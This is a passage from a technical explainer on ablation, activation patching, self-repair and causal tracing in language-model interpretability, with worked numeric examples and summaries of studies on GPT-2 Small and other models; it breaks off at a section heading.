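The mean of h is 0, so mean ablation gives D = 0 and destroys the answer. Resampling replaces h with another +1 or −1, which leaves D unchanged. Only the sign of h varies, and the network never uses it. Mean ablation nevertheless makes h look essential, because it sets h² to 0, a value that never occurs in ordinary runs.

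The table gives the gap for both examples, with L as the squared change in D. The counterfactual partner has the opposite s.

| Replacement | h₁ in D = h₁ + h₂ − 200 | h₂ in D = h₁ + h₂ − 200 | h in D = s·h² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10,001 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For h₁, deletion accounts for 1 of the 10,001 that zero ablation measures, and spoofing accounts for the other 10,000. Mean and optimal ablation agree on h₁ and h₂ because, as Li and Janson note, the mean is the best constant when the loss is a squared distance and the output depends linearly on the component. Squaring h breaks the linearity condition, as does most of what happens inside a transformer.

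Neurons that behave like h may well exist in real models. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots the values of individual entries in the heads' outputs in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words. Most entries had values clustered symmetrically around zero, so zero and mean ablation would replace them with nearly the same value. A minority did not, and one example had two peaks, neither at zero. The paper proposes *peak ablation*, which replaces each entry with its most common value. For h that would be +1 or −1, and D would survive.

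They then ablated increasingly large random selections of these entries in four models. With half of them ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% under peak ablation, 50% under mean ablation and 48% under zero ablation. In RoBERTa with 90% ablated, accuracy was highest under zero ablation, at 11%, compared with 6% under peak ablation. In an image model, the differences between the three constants were not statistically significant. The least damaging constant therefore depends on the model and on how much of it is ablated.

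Resampling did much worse in most of these tests, leaving Mistral between 18% and 27% at the halfway point. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the text models' replacement values from random characters, random tokens or generated text rather than from prompts of the same kind. Much of that damage may therefore be spoofing.

Even resampling from the same task can spoof, because a value that is normal for a component can still be wrong for the sentence around it. Li and Janson compare the Mary-and-John prompts, which come in several sentence patterns, with the task of completing sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18". The second task has a single pattern, so a resampled activation usually comes from a position with the same word. In the Mary-and-John prompts, an activation from a name may replace one at a verb. Resampling did much more damage there than in the single-pattern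 task, where it did relatively little.

Counterfactual prompts avoid most of this mismatch by changing only a few tokens, but some behaviours cannot be studied this way. Li and Janson's examples include the effect of "not", which adds a token and shifts every token after it, and the effect of sentence order in a set of directions.

### The dose scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for how far a replacement moves a component. Take a prompt x, a partner x′ that calls for the opposite answer, and a component whose output is a single number. Let m be the midpoint of its two values and Δ the partner's value minus the original. A replacement v then has the dose

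λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The original value corresponds to a dose of +1, the midpoint to 0, and the partner's value to −1. Removing the signal that distinguishes the prompts therefore means setting the dose to 0.

Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m = 3 and Δ = −4, and setting the activation to zero gives

λ(0) = 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5

Zeroing here inserts a signal for "false" that is 1.5 times as strong as the false statement's own, rather than just removing the signal for "true". When the prompt contains the false statement, Δ is +4 and the same zero has a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the signal already present. An experimenter who tested only false statements might see the model become more confident and conclude that the component had been reducing its confidence.

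Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equally many statements of each kind, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. Suppose the overall mean is 3 and a particular pair has the values 4.2 and 3.8. The pair's midpoint is 4 and its values differ by only 0.4, so the mean has a dose of −5 for the prompt with the higher value. Ahmad and colleagues calculated doses for one or two neurons in each of four language models that judged statements true or false, and under mean ablation the doses reached 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from a balanced set gives a roughly equal chance of a dose of +1, which changes nothing, or −1, which swaps the answer.

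The scale applies only to a component that distinguishes the two prompts. For h₁ in the sum above, with values of 101 and 99, zero has a dose of −100 or +100. For h₂ the difference is 0, so the dose is undefined. With more than two possible answers, a single number is not enough, because different later components may read different contrasts. Ahmad and colleagues use the scale mainly to study how later components seem to compensate for an ablation, but the definition does not depend on how that effect is explained.

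### How much the choice matters in GPT-2 Small

Li and Janson measured the gap for each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ordering of these 156 components and the ordering from counterfactual ablation, where 1 means the orderings are identical.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
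|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the excess over the optimal gap is all spoofing, then spoofing makes up about 89% of the median component's gap under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resampling. The ranking of components by importance also differs noticeably between zero ablation and counterfactual ablation (0.590).

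Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its closely matched prompts cause less conflict inside the model. This is reasonable, but counterfactual ablation also keeps some of the prompt's information, such as the position of the repeated name, so the 0.907 measures agreement between two imperfect methods rather than accuracy.

For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation is 88.9% of the gap under counterfactual ablation, but the average optimal gap is only about an eighth of the average counterfactual gap. A minority of components must therefore have counterfactual gaps far above their optimal ones, which the median does not show. Localisation studies usually name the components with the largest gaps, so the two methods' disagreement about this minority matters more than their agreement about the rest.

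### Scores for whole circuits

Testing a circuit involves ablating everything outside it, so the choice of replacement value affects most of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested three published circuits with different replacement values.

Wang and co-workers, who mapped a circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with means, separately at each token position. The retest changed these choices one at a time:

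- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With token positions kept separate, the median prompt scored well over 100%.
- Resampling instead of using the mean lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating the heads at every position, including those where the circuit uses them, lowered the score.
- Computing the mean from more prompts raised it.
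- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging, instead of averaging the logit differences first, raised it substantially.

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it is not better than a score of 100%. The connection-level test with separate positions also best matches what Wang and co-workers claimed about the circuit. If they had used it, they might have been less confident in the circuit or included different connections. Even with the method fixed, the scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. An average near 87% can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour.

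The second circuit completes variable names in the documentation of Python functions. When connections were ablated, the circuit did much better with mean values as replacements than with resampled ones. The original study of the circuit resampled whole heads, a test that falls between these extremes.

The retest of the third circuit, which recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, shows spoofing directly. With mean ablation of the entire model, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports with no information. With resampling it was 0%, because each replacement prompt named an athlete from a different sport and the model gave that athlete's sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but much higher under mean ablation. The 0% does not refute the original work, which was meant to find where recall happens and not to build a complete circuit, but anyone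 who saw only that score would think the circuit worthless.

The choice of replacement also changes how localised a behaviour appears. Li and Janson searched for circuits of about 1,000 connections out of 32,491 on the Mary-and-John task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits they found had a gap 32% smaller than under counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than under mean ablation and 88% smaller than under resampling. On a plot of effect against number of units, the same network would look more compact with fitted constants than with resampled values.

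### Zeroing heads in reasoning models

Studies of newer models still rely on zero ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that become active when further training turns a language model into a reasoning model. They set the outputs of about five to ten of these "emergent" heads to zero and reran the model on mathematics and science tests. They describe ablation as a proxy for more complex patching experiments, and they treat a difference in performance as "strong causal evidence" that the heads form a critical part of the new reasoning circuits.

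Their results do not support such a strong reading. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 30.0 to 26.6. The contest has 30 questions, so this is a drop of one question. The score on the 2025 contest fell further, from 26.6 to 16.6, or three questions. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Zeroing heads that were active only in the original model raised it by the same amount, and zeroing heads found with trivia questions raised it to 50.0. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the new heads may be unimportant for reasoning or may confuse the model. With so few questions, the increases could also be due to chance.

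Zeroing the trivia heads in the smaller model reduced every score to 0. These heads might carry information essential to reasoning, or they might, like h₂, supply a constant that the model needs to produce usable text. Mean ablation on the same problems would help to distinguish these explanations. If the scores recovered, the heads' prompt-specific information could not have been essential.

Park and colleagues also score answers against the correct ones, whereas Li and Janson measure the distance from the model's original predictions. These measures can give different results, since an ablation that corrects a model's mistakes improves its test score but moves its predictions further from the originals. The distance from the original predictions is usually the better measure for locating the computation behind a behaviour.

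### Is the smallest gap the right one?

The case for optimal ablation assumes that a component's importance is the damage that remains after the best possible replacement. Optimal ablation provably finds the smallest gap, so finding a small gap in an experiment does not confirm that the gap measures importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that no definition of importance is clearly the correct one, and they defend theirs partly by its usefulness.

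A more serious worry is that the fitted constant may help the model in a way that no ordinary value does. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, h = s and g = 0, with g at zero on every prompt, and later layers compute

D = h + g·s

where the s in the second term arrives by a separate route. In ordinary runs the separate route contributes nothing, because g is 0, and the component supplies the whole answer. Zero and mean ablation both set h and g to 0, which gives D = 0. Optimal ablation can instead choose h = 0 and g = 1, which gives D = s and a gap of zero. By that measure the component is unimportant, yet it was doing all the work. The fitted constant has opened a dormant pathway.

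Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to hold many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. However, Hochman and colleagues found a second working path for most facts. These second paths may be dormant mechanisms, which would make such mechanisms more common than Li and Janson expect.

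Li and Janson's evidence from hand-made circuits has the same weakness. On the Mary-and-John task, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had an optimal-ablation gap only 29% lower. Under the other ablations, circuits smaller than the hand-made one had gaps 84% to 85% lower than its gap. Since researchers built the hand-made circuit from a detailed understanding of the model, Li and Janson take this as a sign that the other methods penalise it unfairly. But the constants are fitted to make the rest of the network work with whatever circuit is being tested, so they could also be making up for something the hand-made circuit lacks.

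A researcher can check for such help by comparing a* with the values that the component normally takes. If a* lies well outside them, the fit may have found a state that the model never uses, although a normal-looking constant does not prove that the model uses that state. A more direct check is to compare the other components' contributions after the ablation with those in an ordinary run. If one of them starts to supply the answer only after the ablation, the small gap depends on that change.

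Given these cautions, the optimal gap works best as a lower bound. A large gap is strong evidence, because it means no constant can replace the component and the model depends on how the component's output varies with the prompt. A small gap shows only that some constant can replace the component.

### When the ranking depends on the baseline

No single replacement value is right for every claim, so a ranking of components should count as evidence of localisation only if it holds under several defensible replacements. A replacement is defensible if it removes the information the claim is about and adds as little else as possible. For a claim about one task, the defensible replacements are usually the mean over the task's prompts, values resampled from well-matched prompts and, where prompts can be suitably paired, values from a counterfactual prompt. Zero is also defensible when the component's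 output centres on zero, or when the claim includes constant contributions.

The gaps need not be the same size under every method. In the worked example, the gap for h₁ was 1, 2 or 4 under three reasonable replacements. But the methods should rank the components in the same order, especially at the top. A correlation over all 156 components of GPT-2 Small can be high even if the methods disagree about the five named in a paper.

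When the order changes, the pattern often narrows down the reason. If a component's gap is large under zero ablation but almost disappears under mean ablation or resampling, the component probably supplies a constant, as h₂ does. If the gap is large under both zero and mean ablation but disappears under resampling, later layers probably depend on the output staying within its usual range, as with h₂. If two counterfactuals disagree, the component may carry something that only one of them changes, such as the position of the repeated name. Each finding is narrower than "the behaviour is located here", and a further experiment can test it.

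If the gap is large under every baseline except the optimal one, the result is ambiguous. The other replacements may all have spoofed the model, or the fitted constant may have let it produce the behaviour by another route. Until the researcher has ruled out one of these explanations, they should state the baseline as well as the component, as in "replacing this head with its mean over these prompts removes the behaviour". That result does not yet show that the behaviour is located in the head.

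## Necessity, sufficiency and backup components

An ablation tests whether a network can produce a behaviour without a component, and it may be able to do so even if it normally uses that component on every prompt. If an experimenter ablates an attention head with a defensible replacement value and the model answers exactly as before, this does not show that the head plays no part in the behaviour. Nor does getting the same result for every head in turn show that the behaviour is distributed.

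### Properties that depend on a background

A site is *necessary* for a behaviour if replacing its output in an ordinary run, and letting the rest of the network respond freely, removes the behaviour. It is *sufficient* if copying its output from the ordinary run into a run that lacks the behaviour restores the behaviour. It is *unique* if no separate site of the same kind passes the same test. Researchers often call the removal test *noising* and the restoration test *denoising*.

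Each property depends on the prompts, the replacement value, the state of the rest of the network, and how much of the behaviour has to disappear or return. A head may be unnecessary in the intact model but necessary once another head is removed. A claim of uniqueness must also state which class of sites it covers. If the class includes the full set of states entering a layer, no site is unique, because those states are sufficient at every layer.

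### An OR gate and an AND gate

In this example, two units, A and B, both output 1 in the ordinary run and 0 in a corrupted run, where the prompt lacks the relevant information. The table shows the final output when a later unit combines their outputs in three different ways.

| Later unit computes | Ordinary run | Remove A | Remove A and B | Restore A in the corrupted run | Restore A and B in the corrupted run |
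|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |

Suppose an OR gate has two inputs, A and B, both set to 1. Removing A doesn't change the output, because B still supplies a 1. If both are removed, restoring A alone recovers the output. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and so is B. In an AND gate with the same inputs, removing A changes the output to 0, and restoring A alone after removing both leaves it at 0, so A is necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter who only removed units one at a time would find both inputs to the AND gate but miss both inputs to the OR gate.

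Joint ablation reveals the OR gate. The useful quantity is the *interaction*,

I(A, B) = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

which is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the average. A positive interaction means that each unit covers for the other. The average is the simplest distributed computation, in which the units' shares just add up.

The same OR gate can give different results on different prompts. If a prompt activates A but not B, then A is necessary for the gate's output on that prompt. An average over many prompts would hide this variation.

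Some units fail both single-unit tests even though they belong to a working path. If the output is (A AND B) OR C, and all three units are at 1 in the ordinary run, removing A changes nothing because C still works. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run also does nothing, because B is missing. A becomes necessary only after C is removed. The paths that Hochman and colleagues found for facts have roughly this form, since every layer on a path is essential to that path, but most facts have a second path.

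Testing pairs may not be enough either. If any of three units can supply the output, removing any two of them leaves it unchanged. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and co-workers in which standard circuit searches missed OR-like paths, but combining removal with restoration recovered them.

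### What patching establishes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these distinctions to activation patching. In a typical study, researchers patch a set of components, see the output change, and call that set "the mechanism". Joshi et al. argue that the experiment does not support what this phrase implies, which is that the set is necessary for the behaviour and that no other set would be sufficient. The experiment shows only that intervening on the set is enough to shift the output on average.

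Their sense of "sufficient" is weaker than the one in the gate examples, because an intervention can shift the output without restoring the behaviour. Even an ablation that merely damages the model can shift the output. A patch that recovers 5% of a logit difference is sufficient in their sense but not in the stronger one. Reports of patching should state how much of the behaviour the patch restored.

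Joshi and colleagues also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that, on a particular prompt, the output would have been different had this set been ablated. They say that supporting such a claim requires a model of the system that specifies what is held fixed. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. It is a smaller one here, because an experimenter can run the same network on the same prompt with and without the ablation. The experimenter must still choose whether to let later components respond to the loss of a head or hold them as they were, and the two experiments can give different answers.

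They recommend running both the removal test and the restoration test. Together, these tests would distinguish the OR gate from the AND gate, but establishing uniqueness also requires a search for alternatives.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. They inferred each claim's strength from common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

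### Self-repair

The best-known example of backup components in a language model comes from the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. The circuit that Wang and co-workers mapped includes three attention heads, the primary *name movers*, that help write the right name to the output, and eight backup name movers. Gong and colleagues found that the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's in the intact model. Ablating all three primary heads reduces this gap only to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the primaries and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, a positive interaction like the OR gate's.

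The backup heads change their output when the primaries are removed, unlike B in the OR gate, which outputs 1 whether or not A is present. A *freezing test* can detect this change. The experimenter removes the primaries and holds the backups at the values they had in the intact run. In the OR gate, freezing B leaves the output at 1. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the eight backups increased the fall by 0.57 logits, from 0.28 to about 0.85. The backups' response to the ablation was therefore a case of *self-repair*, a change in later components' contributions that offsets part of an ablation's effect.

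McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair at the scale of whole layers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance to the model's top answer in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's output adds to the answer's logit when passed straight to the model's output step. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and recomputes everything after it.

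They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break components that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in late layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one, layer 20, to contribute substantially more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, though it was only partial.

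Late MLP layers in their examples also compensated in a different way. They lowered the answer's logit while the attention layer was raising it, and lowered it less after that layer was ablated. So part of the apparent repair came from these layers suppressing the answer less, rather than from other components starting to support it.

Dropout cannot explain the effect in McGrath and colleagues' model, which was trained without it. It would have been a natural explanation, because dropout trains a network to work with parts missing.

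### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the gap between direct and total effects into a measure for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Replacing its output with one from an unrelated text reduces this direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

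They applied the measure to ordinary text instead of a single task, using a million tokens for several of the models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. Some heads had sizeable direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from ablating them.

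Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them in that model. The cause is the normalisation before the output step, which divides the final state by a number S proportional to the state's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the state, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the logit is

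Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With invented values of 15 for the original logit, 0.5 for the direct effect and 1.02 for the ratio S/S′, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The direct effect alone would change it by −0.5, so the measured self-repair is 0.29, even though no other component changed its output.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for about 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of MLP neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less when that output is removed, though the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. They concluded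 that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Finding the backups

If backup components hide when an experimenter ablates one head at a time, a search has to remove something first. Gong and colleagues start with a known set of primary components and rank every other component u by

growth(u) = effect of ablating u after the primaries have gone − effect of ablating u in the intact model

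They measure each effect by the squared change in the logits of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the intact model assigns to them, so the score can be calculated without specifying a correct answer.

They also prove that a backup can be impossible to detect from certain measurements of the intact model. For example, suppose the output is A + B + N. In the ordinary run, A outputs 1, and B and N output 0. When A is removed, B switches to 1 and N stays at 0. Before the removal, B and N have the same activation, the same lack of effect when ablated, and the same influence on the output per unit of change, so no score computed from those three quantities can distinguish them.

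To test the method, they removed the three primary name movers and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 Small. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ordering scores 0.5.

| Score used to rank the heads | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
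| Best of the other intact-model scores in the main comparison | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation after removing the primaries | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect when the primaries are removed | 0.941 |

Removing the primary heads is only part of the improvement. Some of the heads that matter after the removal have taken over from the primary heads, while others already mattered before it. Comparing each head's effect before and after the removal distinguishes the two groups.

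The result depends on removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the primaries in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing the 16 closest matches gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC for the true primaries to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so normalisation cannot explain why removing the primaries exposes the backups.

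However, the 0.941 score is not fully independent evidence, because the original labels came from a similar experiment, in which researchers removed the primary heads and looked for heads that began to contribute more to the right name. A score closely aligned with that procedure reached 0.971. A different method, which looks for heads that become active together, also scored 0.93, although the heads it identified were a poorer match for the backups' causal role. The freezing test is better evidence because it does not use the labels. After the primary heads were removed, freezing the eight heads with the most growth caused a loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

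Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, growth and the repair measured by freezing agreed in direction eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also requires a primary set, so someone who knows no part of the circuit cannot use it to decide what to remove.

### Switched on, or always opposing?

Rushing and Nanda's example is compatible with two different networks. In one, a later unit is inactive in ordinary runs and becomes active when the head is removed. In the other, the later unit counteracts the head in ordinary runs and stops doing so when the head is removed.

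| | Backup that switches on | Standing opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Head's contribution in the intact model | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Later unit's contribution in the intact model | 0 | −0.3 |
| Later unit's contribution after removing the head | +0.3 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fall in the logit with the later unit frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The self-repair measure is 0.3 in both networks, and freezing also gives the same result. But the networks differ in what the head does in ordinary runs. In the network where a backup switches on, the head was supplying 0.5, so the ablation understates its role. Where the opposition is permanent, the head's net contribution was only 0.2, which the ablation measured correctly.

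Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing responses of this second sort explain self-repair. A single deletion cannot settle the matter, so they varied the signal gradually on their dose scale, from +1 (the ordinary value) through 0 (no distinguishing signal) to −1 (the partner's value). A unit that switches on should keep its usual contribution until the signal falls far enough, and then rise. A unit that responds in proportion should follow a straight line,

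contribution = own + γ × dose

where "own" is its contribution at dose 0 and γ is a fixed slope. They call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which the model judged correctly. They then looked for the *core*, the units that reliably supported the right verdict and accounted for most of it. The core was one neuron in Llama 3 8B and two in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. To measure a later unit's contribution at each dose, they replaced its value with the one from the partner prompt at the matching dose and recorded how far the verdict margin fell.

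One neuron in Qwen, for example, has fitted contributions of −2.95 logits at dose +1, −1.79 at dose 0 and −0.63 at dose −1. It works against the right verdict in the intact model, but less so as the core's signal weakens. Removing the signal would therefore appear to trigger 1.16 logits of repair, although no backup component has switched on.

Of the 81 directions tested downstream of the core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. This shows that those directions respond to the core, but not that their responses are linear, because linearity was not part of the criterion. The evidence for linearity comes from two intermediate doses, +½ and −½, measured after the lines were fitted. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at those doses, depending on the model. A curve with one extra term fitted them better, with about a sixth of the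 line's weighted squared error. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly linear within the normal range, with some real curvature. They level off beyond dose −1.

A roughly straight line is good evidence against a sharp switch, but it does not by itself show that a unit opposes the answer in ordinary runs. A backup that contributes nothing at full signal and gradually more as the signal weakens would also follow a straight line with a negative slope. "Counterweight" describes how a unit responds to the core, not which answer it supports, and some counterweights support the right verdict in the intact model. One in Mistral has an own contribution of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it adds about 0.22 at dose +1.

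Ahmad and colleagues also found that slopes tend to be steeper when the direction a later unit reads is better aligned with the direction the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Since the alignment comes from the weights alone, this supports their view that the connection exists before anyone intervenes.

### How much the core carries

The same experiment is also relevant to compactness. Swapping the core to its partner's value removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the verdict margin in the four models. This is a large effect for one or two neurons among hundreds of thousands, but the percentage is easy to misread because it comes from a swap.

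A swap removes the core's support for the right verdict and adds support for the wrong one. In Llama it reduced the margin, summed over true and false statements, from 7.78 to 3.67. If the core had been the only source of the verdict, the margin would have become −7.78, and the "share" would have been 200%. If the margin falls steadily between doses +1 and −1, removing the signal without inserting its opposite would reduce the margin by about half as much, or 26% to 28%.

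The core is also neither necessary nor sufficient for the verdict itself. In a check on 50 pairs in each of three models, the average margin still favoured the right verdict after a full swap, for both true and false statements. The right verdict therefore did not depend on the core's correct signal, and the opposite signal was not enough to reverse it. A few neurons can account for an unusually large share of an effect while the rest of the network is still enough to determine the outcome.

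### How far the explanation reaches

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on a circuit they had not chosen, the one published for the Mary-and-John task. They varied the signal from two of the name movers and measured the responses of the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.886, was about seven times that of the next head and belonged to a head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing whatever name the model is about to predict. Most of the backup name movers had small negative slopes, and two had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

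This fits part of what deletion studies reported. The suppressing head suppresses less when the name movers lose their signal, as the late MLP layers did in McGrath and colleagues' model. The backups were also partly active before anyone removed the primary heads, with a direct contribution of 0.57. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as more primary heads were removed, which is compatible with a graded response.

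Self-repair may have more than one cause. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, but they measured this under swaps, which need not shorten the final state. They acknowledge that deletions usually do shorten it, and that normalisation then has a real effect. Rushing and Nanda's 30% therefore still stands as an estimate of that effect for deletions, and the counterweights may also contribute.

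The main experiments also cover only a single task with a one-word answer. The researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes only that selection. The experiments do not determine whether a later unit's contribution changes because the unit computes a different value or because components after it use that value differently. They also do not rule out units that have almost no connection to the core in ordinary runs and switch on only after an ablation. The evidence makes standing, graded responses a likely explanation for much of the self-repair in these two tasks, but Rushing and Nanda's doubt about a single mechanism still applies to ordinary text.

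### What a null result shows

If an ablation has no measurable effect, the site is not necessary for the behaviour on the prompts tested, with the replacement value used, and while the rest of the network responds freely. On this evidence, deleting the site will not remove the behaviour. The result still has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up.

| Possible reason for the null result | Follow-up experiment |
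|---|---|
| Another site does the same job in parallel | Ablate both sites |
| Later components respond to the loss | Ablate the site and freeze later components at their intact values |
| The site's share is too small to detect | Ablate many such sites and see whether the damage adds up |
| The replacement was close to the original value | Use the value from a partner prompt that calls for a different answer |
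| The site plays no part | All of the above find nothing |

If ablating each head on its own has no effect, the behaviour could be distributed across many heads or produced in full by any one of several. Ablating larger sets can help distinguish these cases, but only if the experimenter looks at the result for each set as well as the average. Suppose that either of two heads in GPT-2 Small could produce the whole behaviour. A random half of the model's 144 heads would include both about 25% of the time, so the average damage over many random halves would be about 25%. This average would rise smoothly as the sets grew, much as it would if many heads were involved, but each set would either leave the behaviour intact or destroy it. If all 144 heads contributed equally and their effects added up, every random half would do 50% of the damage. Evidence for a distributed mechanism therefore has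 to include damage that accumulates in a similar way across many different sets. At least some of the tests must also freeze later components, so that self-repair does not hide each head's contribution.

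## Causal tracing: corrupting the input and restoring one state

Causal tracing corrupts a model's input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores one internal state, whereas ablation removes something from a model that can give the right answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used causal tracing to look for where GPT models recall facts, and reported a peak in the effect of restoration in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Later studies found that the height of this peak depends heavily on how the experimenter corrupts the input, measures the answer and groups the layers.

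### The three runs

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should end with "Seattle". The experimenter runs the model on it three times:

1. In the *clean run*, they leave the prompt alone and save every internal state.
2. In the *corrupted run*, they add random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The rest of the prompt stays intact.
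3. In the *restored run*, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with the saved clean state. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

fraction recovered = indirect effect / total effect

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced this prompt in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. Suppose restoring some site raises the probability to 0.300 (an invented value). The indirect effect is then 0.299, or 32% of the total effect.

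### Small gaps and large fractions

The fraction puts strongly and weakly known facts on one scale, but it becomes unstable when the corruption barely changes the answer. Here is the Space Needle next to an invented fact that the model hardly knows:

| Fact | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Indirect effect | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.299 | 32% |
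| Weakly known fact | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.006 | 60% |

The average of the two fractions is 46%, and in that average a gain of 0.006, which could easily be chance, counts for nearly twice as much as a gain of 0.299. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 33%, because the weakly known fact then has little weight. A study that reports a fraction should therefore state which average it used and how it treated small gaps.

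Dividing by the corrupted probability alone causes a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated an earlier study of arithmetic that used such a measure and found the same very sharp peak. They traced its sharpness largely to the denominator, which was usually tiny. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.300 is scored as 299, while an equal rise from 0.010 to 0.309 is scored as about 30.

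### The original results

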